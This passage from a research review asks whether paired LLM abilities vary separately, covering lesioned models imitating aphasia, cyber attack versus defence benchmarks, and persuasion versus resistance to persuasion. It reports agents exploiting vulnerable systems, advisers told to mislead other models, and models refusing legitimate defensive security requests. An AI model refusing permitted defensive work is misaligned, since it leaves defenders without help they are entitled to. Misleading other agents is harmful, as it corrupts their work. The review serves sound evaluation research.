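Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to reproduce two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. The researchers fine-tuned two models on transcripts from each group to find the components most involved in imitating that group's speech. They then disabled 0.5% to 2% of the components and gave the models a text version of a clinical test.

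Targeted lesions lowered the test score more than random lesions of the same size, and larger lesions lowered it further. These are two of the controls, and they show that the chosen components matter for language. But the score combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, which makes it a composite measure in Sternberg's sense. Both kinds of lesion lowered it, so it can't show opposite patterns. Reporting the four parts separately would be a better test, because a Broca lesion should harm speech more than comprehension.

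Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, examined individual symptoms. They made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each, and compared the models' answers with 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia. Repetitive loops were more common in the models' answers (43.4%, against 10.9% of the human samples), while unclear meaning was more common in the human samples (45.2%, against 14.4% of the models' answers). In a smaller set that experts labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia but none of the 255 model texts did, which suggests that a lesioned model can share some of a patient's symptoms without sharing the overall pattern.

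Roll and colleagues found that damaging attention components produced a different mixture of symptoms than damaging feed-forward components, which process each position in the text separately. The difference was small, but it appeared across models and levels of severity, and it remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms overall. This is good evidence that the two kinds of component have different functions, but it doesn't identify two abilities that depend on them.

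*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compared ablation with steering in 11 models. For ablation, it searched for attention heads whose removal made a model's version of *Cinderella*, or its instructions for making a sandwich, read like the speech of someone with a particular type of aphasia. A trained classifier judged the text, and the search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts.

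On new prompts, however, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions did damage the models, whose median score on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4. But the type of aphasia depended on the prompt used in the search. Without the new prompts, the study would have appeared to show two specific impairments.

To steer the model, the researchers recorded its internal activity as it read transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, then added the average difference between the two to its activity as it wrote. Steering carried over to new prompts much better. At least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 Broca-steered answers as Broca-like and 9 as Wernicke-like. Of the 77 Wernicke-steered answers, 13 were labelled Broca-like and 44 Wernicke-like by the same standard.

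That is a crossed pattern, but in style of speech rather than ability. A steered model may write broken sentences while its grammatical ability is intact, just as an actor can imitate a limp without an injured leg. Researchers could check this by testing the steered models on grammar and comprehension.

The study also shows why steering needs random controls. Removing a lesion's matching direction from a model's activity stopped the aphasia-like output in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction did so in 50 or 51, so the first result is little evidence of a specific repair. Nearly all the supposedly repaired answers were scrambled text.

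### Shared and language-specific lesions

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether models process English, Chinese and French with the same parameters. In six models, they zeroed small groups of parameters that mattered either for all three languages or mainly for one. They then measured how well each model's internal activity predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

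Removing the shared parameters lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. Cui and colleagues included random lesions as a control, but the overall damage was enormous. In one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged would fail almost any test, so the result is weak evidence about what the languages share. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest graded lesions and comparisons matched for overall performance.

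The language-specific lesions are more informative. They did less damage, and each weakened the model's predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of the matching language. One general kind of damage could not easily produce that pattern. But predicting a French speaker's brain activity is not the same as understanding French, so showing that skill in French and skill in Chinese can change separately would require testing each lesioned model in both languages.

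### Both directions in one model

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) come close to meeting Sternberg's standard with two narrow abilities, copying text exactly and carrying over its meaning. They ranked attention heads twice, first by how much each helped to copy random strings and then by how much each helped to copy whole words and names. They then removed increasing numbers of heads from the top of each list.

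Removing the heads for whole words lowered the model's accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left its ability to copy nonsense intact. Removing the heads for exact copying did the reverse. When a model without 32 of the exact-copying heads had to copy a short computer program, it wrote a different program that did the same thing.

The study chose the heads with one task and tested them with others, used graded doses of damage, and found dissociations in both directions. The pattern was clear in three of the four models and less clear in Pythia. The abilities are also much closer to single operations than those most benchmarks measure, which makes it easier to say what the heads do.

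In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested much broader abilities, using 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons, the units of the network. Then, while the model did other tasks, they replaced those neurons' activity with activity from a slightly different problem, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15.

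| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

All the lesions were the same size, so each domain serves as a control for the others. The pattern also held in each model, with other lesion sizes, and whether the lesions set activity to zero or to its average. Shared vocabulary among tasks in the same domain does not seem to explain the pattern, because GPT-2, an early model that could not do the reasoning tasks, represented the meanings of the words but showed only a split between language and everything else.

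This is the strongest evidence here that broad abilities can change separately within one model. It is strongest for language, since the other lesions had small but noticeable effects outside their own domains. The figures for other domains are averages across three domains, so a claim about one pair, such as social and physical reasoning, needs the results for that pair. Some tasks in the same domain are also closely related, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which probably makes the drops in the middle column larger.

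Hanna and colleagues had found a much weaker contrast. Their language tasks overlapped with one another only slightly more than with other tasks (15% against 11%), whereas Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. Hanna and colleagues used smaller models and compared circuits that recovered most of a task's performance, rather than only the neurons most important to the task. Their language tasks also ranged widely, from verb agreement to knowing that a rose is a type of flower. Whether a network appears to have a separate part for language may therefore depend on which tasks researchers choose and how they define a part.

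### Backups that hide a shared mechanism

In Feucht and colleagues' experiment, the model could still copy ordinary English words after either kind of lesion. Their explanation is that a model can copy English either exactly or by meaning, so each set of heads can compensate for the loss of the other. Someone who removed only one set might conclude that it plays no part in copying English.

Larger models may have more backups for damaged parts. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, but symptoms appeared when they damaged several layers at once. Later components can also compensate immediately for a missing one by changing their output. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a 14-billion-parameter model has more capacity to compensate in this way than smaller models.

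Backups can produce a misleading double dissociation. Suppose A and B both use component C, but B can use component D instead when C is missing. Removing C lowers A and spares B. If B also needs a component E that A doesn't use, removing E lowers B and spares A. The abilities are separately modifiable, even though the intact model uses C for both.

Removing C and D together would reveal the backup. If B survives the loss of either one but not both, C must be able to support B. It is hard to know which components to remove together, because a network with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of them. Another approach is to isolate a circuit and test whether it is sufficient for a task, rather than whether the model can do without it. If a small circuit containing C can perform both A and B, and fails at both without C, the two abilities can share a mechanism even though the whole model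 can still do B without C.

### Retraining

Fine-tuning can change parameters throughout a network, so it reveals less about mechanisms than a precise lesion does, but it is closer to what developers do when they add or remove an ability. Yuan's retraining damaged sorting but spared extraction, which meets half of Sternberg's standard. Meeting the other half would take a training run that damaged extraction but spared sorting.

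The equivalent of a random lesion is a control run with the same amount of training on unrelated text. It shows how much B changes after further training, whatever the subject.

A lower score on A may not mean that the model has lost the ability, because fine-tuning can teach a model to stop using an ability it still has. If a few examples of A quickly restore the score, the ability was more likely suppressed than lost. A higher score can also mislead. A model trained on thousands of sums may learn a shortcut that works only for similar sums, so researchers should test it on different kinds of arithmetic before concluding that it has improved at arithmetic in general.

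## Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Software often contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let outsiders do things the owner didn't intend. Attackers write exploits to take advantage of these flaws, and defenders write patches to remove them. Researchers test both skills in AI agents, which are models connected to tools for reading files, running commands and editing code.

People draw three conclusions from such tests, and each needs different evidence:

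- *Models are better at attack than at defence.* This needs tasks of comparable difficulty and a stated standard of success for each. It concerns levels, so it would not show that the two skills are distinct.
- *Attack and defence skills rank models differently.* This is a claim of separate variation, and it needs both scores for many models.
- *Developers can train one skill without the other.* This is a claim of separate change. It needs a model tested before and after training, with a clear gain in one skill and an equivalence test showing that the other barely moved.

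### The step that both sides share

Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or repair it, so tests of either skill also measure the ability to find flaws. Suppose a model finds a flaw with probability F and, once it has found the flaw, can exploit it with probability X and repair it with probability R. Its attack score is F × X and its defence score is F × R. If the logarithms of F, X and R are uncorrelated across models and have equal variance, the logarithms of the two scores correlate at 0.5, solely because both scores include F.

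A benchmark can remove this overlap by telling the agent where the flaw is. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without this help on flaws in open-source programs. Three newer models patched 83% to 87% of the flaws when given a crash report for each. Without a crash report, they found a flaw and made the program crash in only 40% to 68% of tasks, but then produced a valid patch in 92% to 97% of those cases (calculated for this report). Finding flaws was the bottleneck, so a model that searched better would score higher on both attack and defence.

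Defence is also harder to score. A working exploit is proof that an attack succeeds, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench*, but a patch that stops one exploit may leave other routes open or disable a useful feature. According to *PatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of an older set of patching tasks, which checked each patch against a single known exploit. *CWE-bench* is stricter, because agents must find the flaws themselves, block every exploit in the test and keep the software working. The best of its 11 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 67.1% of the time.

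### A competition between copies of one model

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) compared attack and defence directly. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, so there were 46 trials per role.

| Standard of success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
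|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: also kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence did significantly better than attack by the loosest standard (p = 0.0193), but there was no significant difference by the two stricter standards, which Balassone and colleagues interpret as "near-parity".

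The data do not show parity. If a successful defence must keep services available, the 90% interval for the attack rate minus the defence rate is about −11 to +19 points (calculated for this report), so two one-sided tests would establish equivalence only with a margin of more than 19 points. If it must also keep intruders out, the interval is about −1 to +27 points, so attack could have a large advantage.

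Defenders also started with full control of their own machine, while attackers knew only the address of the other machine. A different starting point or time limit could have changed which side did better.

The study provides little evidence on whether attack and defence are distinct capabilities, because every agent ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. By this report's count, 8 of the 13 teams that broke in also patched a flaw, compared with 17 of the 33 that did not break in. These differences between teams reflect the machines and luck rather than differences in ability between models.

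### Scores for the same models on both tasks

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) gave eight agents descriptions of 40 real flaws to exploit and patch. The models are now old, but the results show how much the software around a model matters. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the flaws in Codex, a program designed for coding, and 35% in a simpler program that the researchers wrote. Its exploit scores were much closer, at 47.5% in Codex and 37.5% in the simpler program.

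Exploit and patch scores had a rank correlation of only 0.13 across all eight agents, but 0.71 among the five models that ran in the researchers' own program. Some of the apparent separation between attack and defence may therefore come from the coding tools, which seem to help more with patching.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and program on smart contracts, which are pieces of code that run on a blockchain and often control money. The exploit and patch tasks came from the same collection of past incidents, though only some incidents were suitable for patching. The researchers told the agents the type and location of each flaw before they exploited or patched it. They also switched off safety filters where they could, so the scores should reflect ability more than willingness.

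| Model | Finding (%) | Exploiting (%) | Patching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5 | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5 | 43.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9 | 37.4 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.8 | 24.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2 | 20.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
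| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Most models do better at exploiting than patching, whereas the coding programs in *BountyBench* did better at patching. Here too, the scores depend on how success is defined. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also let legitimate transactions through.

The rank correlation between exploiting and patching is 0.62, but it depends heavily on GPT-5.2, which is the best at patching and the third worst at exploiting. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5.2's patching score as 17.5%, which would raise the correlation to 0.89. It is unclear which score is right. The paper calls 23.4% the best patching score, which is consistent with GPT-5.2 scoring 17.5%, but 17.5% of the 94 patching cases is not a whole number.

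### When a refusal looks like a lack of skill

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested 16 models on attack puzzles and on defensive investigations, in which an agent searches computer logs to reconstruct a past intrusion. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on attack and 88.4% on defence, but it refused all 117 attack attempts. Its attack score therefore doesn't measure its skill at attack, and the gap between the two scores isn't evidence that the capabilities are distinct.

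GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4% on attack. In a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, its attack score rose to 87.2% and its defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs.

The rank correlation between attack and defence across the 16 models is about 0.10 when refusals are counted as failures. Using the later GPT-5.6 runs and leaving out Claude Fable 5 raises it to 0.64.

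The table lists these correlations, all calculated for this report. The intervals use a standard error of √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)), which is slightly larger than Fisher's because these are rank correlations.

| Comparison | Number of agents or models | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BountyBench* flaws, all agents | 8 | 0.13 | −0.64 to 0.76 |
| *BountyBench* flaws, one agent program | 5 | 0.71 | −0.58 to 0.98 |
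| Smart contracts, GPT-5.2 patching at 24.5% | 10 | 0.62 | −0.08 to 0.91 |
| Smart contracts, GPT-5.2 patching at 17.5% | 10 | 0.89 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| Puzzles and logs, refusals as failures | 16 | 0.10 | −0.42 to 0.57 |
| Puzzles and logs, later runs without Fable | 15 | 0.64 | 0.13 to 0.88 |

The last interval lies just below 0.9, but that is weak evidence of two skills because the scores are noisy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues divided their defensive tasks into a public set and a private one, and the rankings of the 11 agents on even these two sets had a correlation of only 0.82. Solving puzzles and searching logs also differ in ways unrelated to attack and defence. Some models could answer many of the log questions from memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any logs.

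*CyberGym-E2E* gives clearer evidence by comparing two models. GPT-5.2-Codex found and triggered flaws in 30.2% of 615 tasks, compared with 18.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in Claude Code. But when given the crash reports, GPT-5.2-Codex patched 58.5% of the flaws and Claude Sonnet 4.5 patched 77.4%. Both differences are far too large to be explained by which tasks happened to be chosen, and a single ability that raises both scores could not put a different model ahead on each.

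Spending limits could have distorted this comparison, since each attempt had a budget of $10. Removing that limit for Claude Opus 4.6 raised its finding score from 39.7% to 66.3%, but its patching score only from 84.1% to 85.8%. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising the budget from $5 to $10 had increased the share of tasks completed from start to finish only from 10.4% to 10.6%, so a larger budget would probably not have closed the gap.

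The crossover is therefore good evidence that the abilities to find flaws and to patch them can vary separately, at least for models combined with their usual agent programs. But it does not show that attack and defence are distinct capabilities, because both require finding flaws.

Developers and governments often test only attack. Kassianik and colleagues cite Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which covered attack puzzles, simulated networks, and finding and exploiting flaws. Such tests can show how dangerous a model is, but without matching defence scores they cannot show whether models rank differently on attack and defence.

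### Training one skill without the other

None of these comparisons shows whether a developer could improve defence without improving attack. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a model trained for defence that did better than leading general models at judging whether code contained flaws. It scored 0.873 on F1, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Recognising flaws is useful to defenders, but attackers also need to do it, so a good score cannot show that the training improved defence alone.

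A better experiment would train one copy of a model to repair flaws whose locations it is given. A second copy would receive the same amount of training on ordinary code. The researchers would test whether the first copy had improved at patching while its ability to exploit known flaws stayed within a stated margin of the second copy's. They would also need to test how well it finds flaws, because a model that learns to repair flaws may also learn to recognise them.

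### The policy argument

Some researchers want to give defenders an advantage through differential access, which means deciding who can use an AI system based on how dangerous its skills are and how much particular defenders would benefit. Developers might promote low-risk tools widely, offer riskier ones only to vetted users, and restrict the most dangerous to a few trusted organisations. This doesn't require attack and defence to be distinct, because it limits who can use a skill rather than which skills the model has. For example, a developer could let the maintainers of important software use a model that finds flaws before releasing it to everyone else.

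A cruder approach is to refuse requests that sound like attacks, but this can deny help to defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of similar requests without them.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need offensive skill. Attackers can remove the safeguards from models they run themselves, and cheap automated attacks can be profitable even if most fail. Zhuo and colleagues also doubt that removing examples of exploits from training data would make a model harmless, since it could still attack systems using general reasoning and programming skill. If that is right, training a model to be a better programmer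 will tend to improve both attack and defence.

But Zhuo and colleagues also propose using what offensive agents learn to build defence-only agents that developers could release safely. The offensive agents would stay in isolated, closely monitored test environments. This plan can work only if the skills of attack and defence are separable to some degree, and the defence-only agents would still have to detect flaws, which is the part of defence most useful to attackers.

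The benefit of training defensive skills selectively depends on where defenders struggle. In *CyberGym-E2E*, newer models could patch most flaws once they had found them, so better defence would mostly require getting better at finding flaws, which would help attackers too. In *CyberChainBench*, even the best models patched less than a quarter of the flaws after learning where they were. Training models to repair flaws could improve defence more there, and it might help attackers less.

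## Persuading and resisting persuasion

Researchers can test attack and defence on software that stays the same from one test to the next, but a test of persuasion always involves a second party. A model persuades when its arguments change what someone else concludes or does, and it resists persuasion when others' arguments fail to change its own conclusions or actions. Both abilities matter for AI agents that exchange messages while they work.

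Published claims conflict on how persuading and resisting persuasion are related. Robinson and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that puzzle-solving, persuasion and vigilance are "dissociable" in LLMs. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025) reported a "persuader-persuadable duality", in which the best persuaders are also the easiest to persuade.

### Five models and ten puzzles

The February study used Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Five models tried ten puzzles alone and then with advice, and each also served as an adviser. A planning program gave the advisers the solution, so even a weak puzzle-solver could give good advice. The advisers were told either to help the player or to make it waste moves or get stuck.

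A model's persuasion score measures how much its advice changed players' results, and its vigilance score measures how well it used good advice and discarded bad. Advice can change the result only when it is bad and the model would have solved the puzzle alone, or when it is good and the model would have failed, so unaided performance determines which trials count towards vigilance. The same vigilance score can therefore mean different things for different models. If a model solves nearly every puzzle alone, almost all the trials that count involve bad advice, while a weaker model's score depends more on how it handles good advice.

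Robinson and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the capacities are dissociable. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, the two best puzzle-solvers, differed in vigilance, and two regressions found no significant relation between the capacities. The regressions had 44 and 45 degrees of freedom, but each would have had three with one case per model, so the researchers must have counted each model many times.

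If anything, persuasion and vigilance go together in the averages for the five models, with a correlation of 0.51 and a 95% interval from −0.68 to 0.96. (The correlations in this section were calculated for this report from published scores, except for one that Robinson and colleagues report.) Counting only bad advice, the correlation is 0.73, but it falls to −0.36 when GPT-5 is excluded. Unaided performance and persuasion correlate at 0.77, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.98. These data are compatible with either three unrelated abilities or a single one.

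The contrast between GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast shows that a nearly perfect score on these puzzles is no guarantee against bad advice. But the puzzles may have been too easy to show a difference in skill. On 15 harder puzzles, GPT-5 solved six and Grok 4 Fast solved three. Chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.43, calculated for this report), but so could a real advantage for GPT-5.

The contrast is some evidence that persuasion and vigilance are linked. In a follow-up on one puzzle, where advisers did not have the solution, GPT-5 was again both the most persuasive and the most vigilant model, and Grok 4 Fast was sometimes poor at both.

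### Six models and three tasks

The October 2026 version uses six newer models and more realistic tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites that included real malware, choose the best of several second-hand listings that included a real scam, or decide which of four code changes to accept. GPT-5 wrote all the advice, which gave every model the same adviser but means the new data can't show whether persuasion and vigilance are related.

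Robinson and colleagues again call performance "dissociable" from vigilance, citing a correlation of 0.28 between unaided scores and scores under bad advice. The estimate of this correlation is too imprecise to rule out a moderately strong relation. The models' average unaided scores also ranged only from 67% to 74%, which probably lowered the correlation. When each model's scores are averaged over the three tasks, the correlation across the six models is 0.51, but it falls to −0.16 without Gemini 3.6 Flash.

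Which models appear vigilant also depends on the task. Scores under bad advice correlate at −0.21 between the website and code tasks, −0.32 between the website and shopping tasks, and 0.48 between the code and shopping tasks. With bad advice, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website task but only 10 on the code task. The website task had only four problems, so each was worth 25 points. If these scores are mostly noise, they will correlate weakly with anything, including unaided performance.

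Robinson and colleagues also ran the six models on Sokoban, where unaided scores had a standard deviation of 26 points, compared with 7 to 17 on the other tasks. This wider spread made Sokoban a better place to look for a relation between performance and vigilance, but the correlation they report excludes it.

### An inverse relation in nine models

Roy tested nine small open models. In each trial, one model took on an invented persona, such as a Ghanaian fisherman, and wrote a paragraph for or against a propaganda statement. Another model, with its own persona, answered five questions about whether the statement was true, before and after reading the paragraph. Roy measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets of answers match and increases as they become more different.

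Across all nine models, the rank correlation between persuading and resisting persuasion is only −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.53. The supposed trade-off between the two depends on Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini, which ranked first and third as persuaders and were the two easiest models to persuade. Without them, the correlation is +0.43. Llama-3.1-8B was the second-best persuader and the third most resistant, while Qwen1.5-7B was the worst persuader and the third easiest to persuade.

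The measure also ignores the direction of a change and records only its size, so a model that reacted against an argument would count as persuaded by it.

Roy's persuaders also differed little. The best produced about 26% more change than the weakest, whereas the most persuadable listener changed about six times as much as the least persuadable. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that models varied far more in susceptibility than in ability to persuade. Any relation between the ability to persuade and resistance to persuasion is hard to detect when persuaders are this similar.

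In some studies of deception games, the ability to lie appears separate from the ability to detect lies. *WOLF* (2025) describes several in which models lied convincingly but were poor at detecting lies. Models in these studies were better at lying than at detecting lies, but the best liars could still be the best lie detectors.

### Scores that depend on the opponents

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had four models try to convince one another, and themselves, of false facts. Falcon was the most successful against listeners that gave in easily, while Qwen did best against GPT-4o and LLaMA, which were harder to persuade. Whether Falcon or Qwen is the better persuader therefore depends on the mix of listeners, and the paper ranks Falcon first in one passage and Qwen first in another.

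Tournaments can also make persuading and resisting persuasion look related when they aren't. Suppose five models are equally persuasive, but one gives in to 10% of arguments and the other four give in to 50%. If no model plays against itself, the resistant model faces four opponents that each give in half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Each of the others faces three of those opponents and the resistant model, so it succeeds only 40% of the time. The most resistant model would look like the best persuader only because it never faces itself.

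Pairing models with themselves solves that problem but adds another. When a model persuades itself, the same conversation raises its persuasion score and lowers its resistance score, so chance successes in these conversations push the correlation between the two scores down. In Ju and colleagues' study, which used four models, a quarter of the conversations behind each score paired a model with itself.

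Ratings based on wins and losses have similar problems. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 games using Elo, a chess system that rates players by their results against one another. In one group of games, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters came second and a version with 12 billion came last. In negotiation games, nine of the ten models were too close to rank.

### Resistance and stubbornness

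A model can resist bad arguments by recognising that they are bad or by ignoring all arguments. To distinguish the two, researchers also have to give it good arguments.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on knowledge and one on safety. Over three turns, the researchers argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. On the knowledge questions, models that accepted more misleading arguments also tended to accept more corrections, with a correlation of 0.85 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.97). On the safety questions, the correlation was 0.59 (−0.12 to 0.90). A test that used only misleading arguments would therefore have ranked the models partly by how rarely they changed their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

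This table shows results on the safety questions for three of the models and for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Tan and colleagues trained on examples of persuasion. The last column, calculated for this report, is the log-odds of accepting a correction minus the log-odds of accepting a misleading argument. It measures discernment, as in the earlier comparison of dangerous and safe requests.

| Model | Corrections accepted | Misleading arguments accepted | Discernment |
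|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 12.5% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.7% | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 71.7% | 94.2% | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to resist | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to resist and to accept corrections | 70.3% | 14.0% | 2.7 |

GPT-4o was the hardest of the nine original models to mislead, but GPT-4o-mini was more discerning. The version of Llama trained only to resist would score almost perfectly on a test that used only misleading arguments, but it also rejected nearly every correction.

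The last row suggests that developers can make a model more resistant to misleading arguments without making it more stubborn. The share of corrections it accepted fell by only 1.3 points. However, training also made the model's first answers more accurate, which left about 52 wrong answers to correct, compared with about 132 before. Counting each question as one case, the 90% interval for the change runs from about −14 to +11 points (calculated for this report), so a substantial drop in accepted corrections remains possible. On the knowledge questions, this version still accepted 74% of misleading arguments.

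The original Llama-3.1-8B was the easiest of the nine models to mislead on both sets of questions, yet Roy ranked a version of it third for resistance. Getting a model to change a multiple-choice answer may be a very different test from getting a persona to change its opinion of propaganda. A model could also score well on Roy's measure because it failed to understand what it read. Qwen1.5-1.8B ranked second for resistance, but when Roy later used it to judge whether texts were biased, it flagged almost none of them under any condition. It may have resisted arguments because it reacted little to any text.

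Robinson and colleagues did include good advice, and their results show how easily a remedy for gullibility can make a model stubborn. Their "vigilance harness" prompts a model separately for which action the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. A formula then chooses between the adviser's action and the model's own, based on how trustworthy the adviser seems and how well the model usually does alone.

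| | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| With the harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The last row is the models' average unaided score. Robinson and colleagues say that the harness largely retains the benefit of good advice, but it kept only 2.7 of the 19.9 points that good advice had added. The harness could still be useful if its settings allowed more trust in good advisers, but in these results a model that ignored all advice would have scored slightly higher on average than one with the harness.

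### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could avoid opponent effects by using a fixed panel of advisers and players from outside the cohort. Every model in the cohort would advise the same players and receive advice from the same advisers. No model would meet itself, and no conversation would count towards both of a model's scores.

The models should be able to solve each problem alone about half the time, so that advice can either help or harm. Each model would attempt every problem without advice, with good advice and with bad advice, in separate conversations. The researchers could then measure discernment separately from a general readiness to follow advice. Tan and colleagues could not separate the two as cleanly because they tested corrections and misleading arguments on different questions.

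Persuasion needs two scores as well, one for arguing for right answers and one for arguing for wrong answers. A model may persuade well only when it is arguing for the right answer, or it may be reluctant to deceive. Ju and colleagues attribute LLaMA's weak performance as a persuader to its conservative safety mechanisms, so its score may not show how persuasive it could be. Recording refusals and half-hearted arguments would help identify such cases.

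The study should also measure what models do, not just what they say. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found no reliable evidence that larger shifts in agents' stated views led to larger changes in how they later carried out coding and research tasks. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* found that different persuasion tests often rank models differently, so the study needs at least two kinds of task. If a model's vigilance on one task doesn't predict its vigilance on another, there is no single vigilance ability to compare with persuasion.

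A study needs more models when the true correlation between persuasion and discernment is higher. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.8, and the aim is to show that the two correlate at less than 0.9 after correction for noise. For 80% power, the study would need about 30 independent models if the true correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.7 (calculated for this report).

Training experiments could test whether the two abilities change separately, and would need far fewer models. Ju and colleagues raised three models' success rates by training them to choose better persuasion strategies. Researchers could test the discernment of models like these before and after training, compare them with a control group trained on unrelated conversations, and check whether any change stays within a margin fixed in advance. They could also train models to be more discerning, as Tan and colleagues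 did, and run the same check on their persuasiveness.

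## What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers need evidence to tell whether attacking and defending are one ability or two, but ability and propensity differ by definition. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to make a biological weapon but refuses to explain it. Researchers still have to find out whether a particular score reflects ability, propensity or a mixture, and how well one predicts the other across models.

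### Too little and too much

More ability never makes a model worse at a task that it is trying to do. Statistical models of test scores, such as the one that Desai and colleagues fitted, therefore usually assume a rising curve:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

P is the chance of success, θ and b are again the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. Either too much or too little of a propensity can cause failures. For example, a model that is too cautious may refuse harmless requests, while one that isn't cautious enough may comply with dangerous ones.

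Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a formula for this. In one of their examples, a model that prefers red objects must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Each question therefore has an interval of acceptable propensities, from a lower end l to an upper end u:

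P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Now θ is the model's propensity, r = (u − l)/2 is half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. The first factor falls when the propensity is too weak, and the second falls when it is too strong. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success certain at the midpoint, however narrow the interval is. Replacing a with a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps P close to 0.5 at both ends.

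For an interval from −2 to 4 with a = 1, r is 3 and a′ is about 1.40. A model with a propensity of 1 always succeeds, one at −2 succeeds 52% of the time, and one at 6 succeeds 6% of the time (calculated for this report). If the upper end moves to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve, so an ability is the special case in which a higher value never lowers the chance of success.

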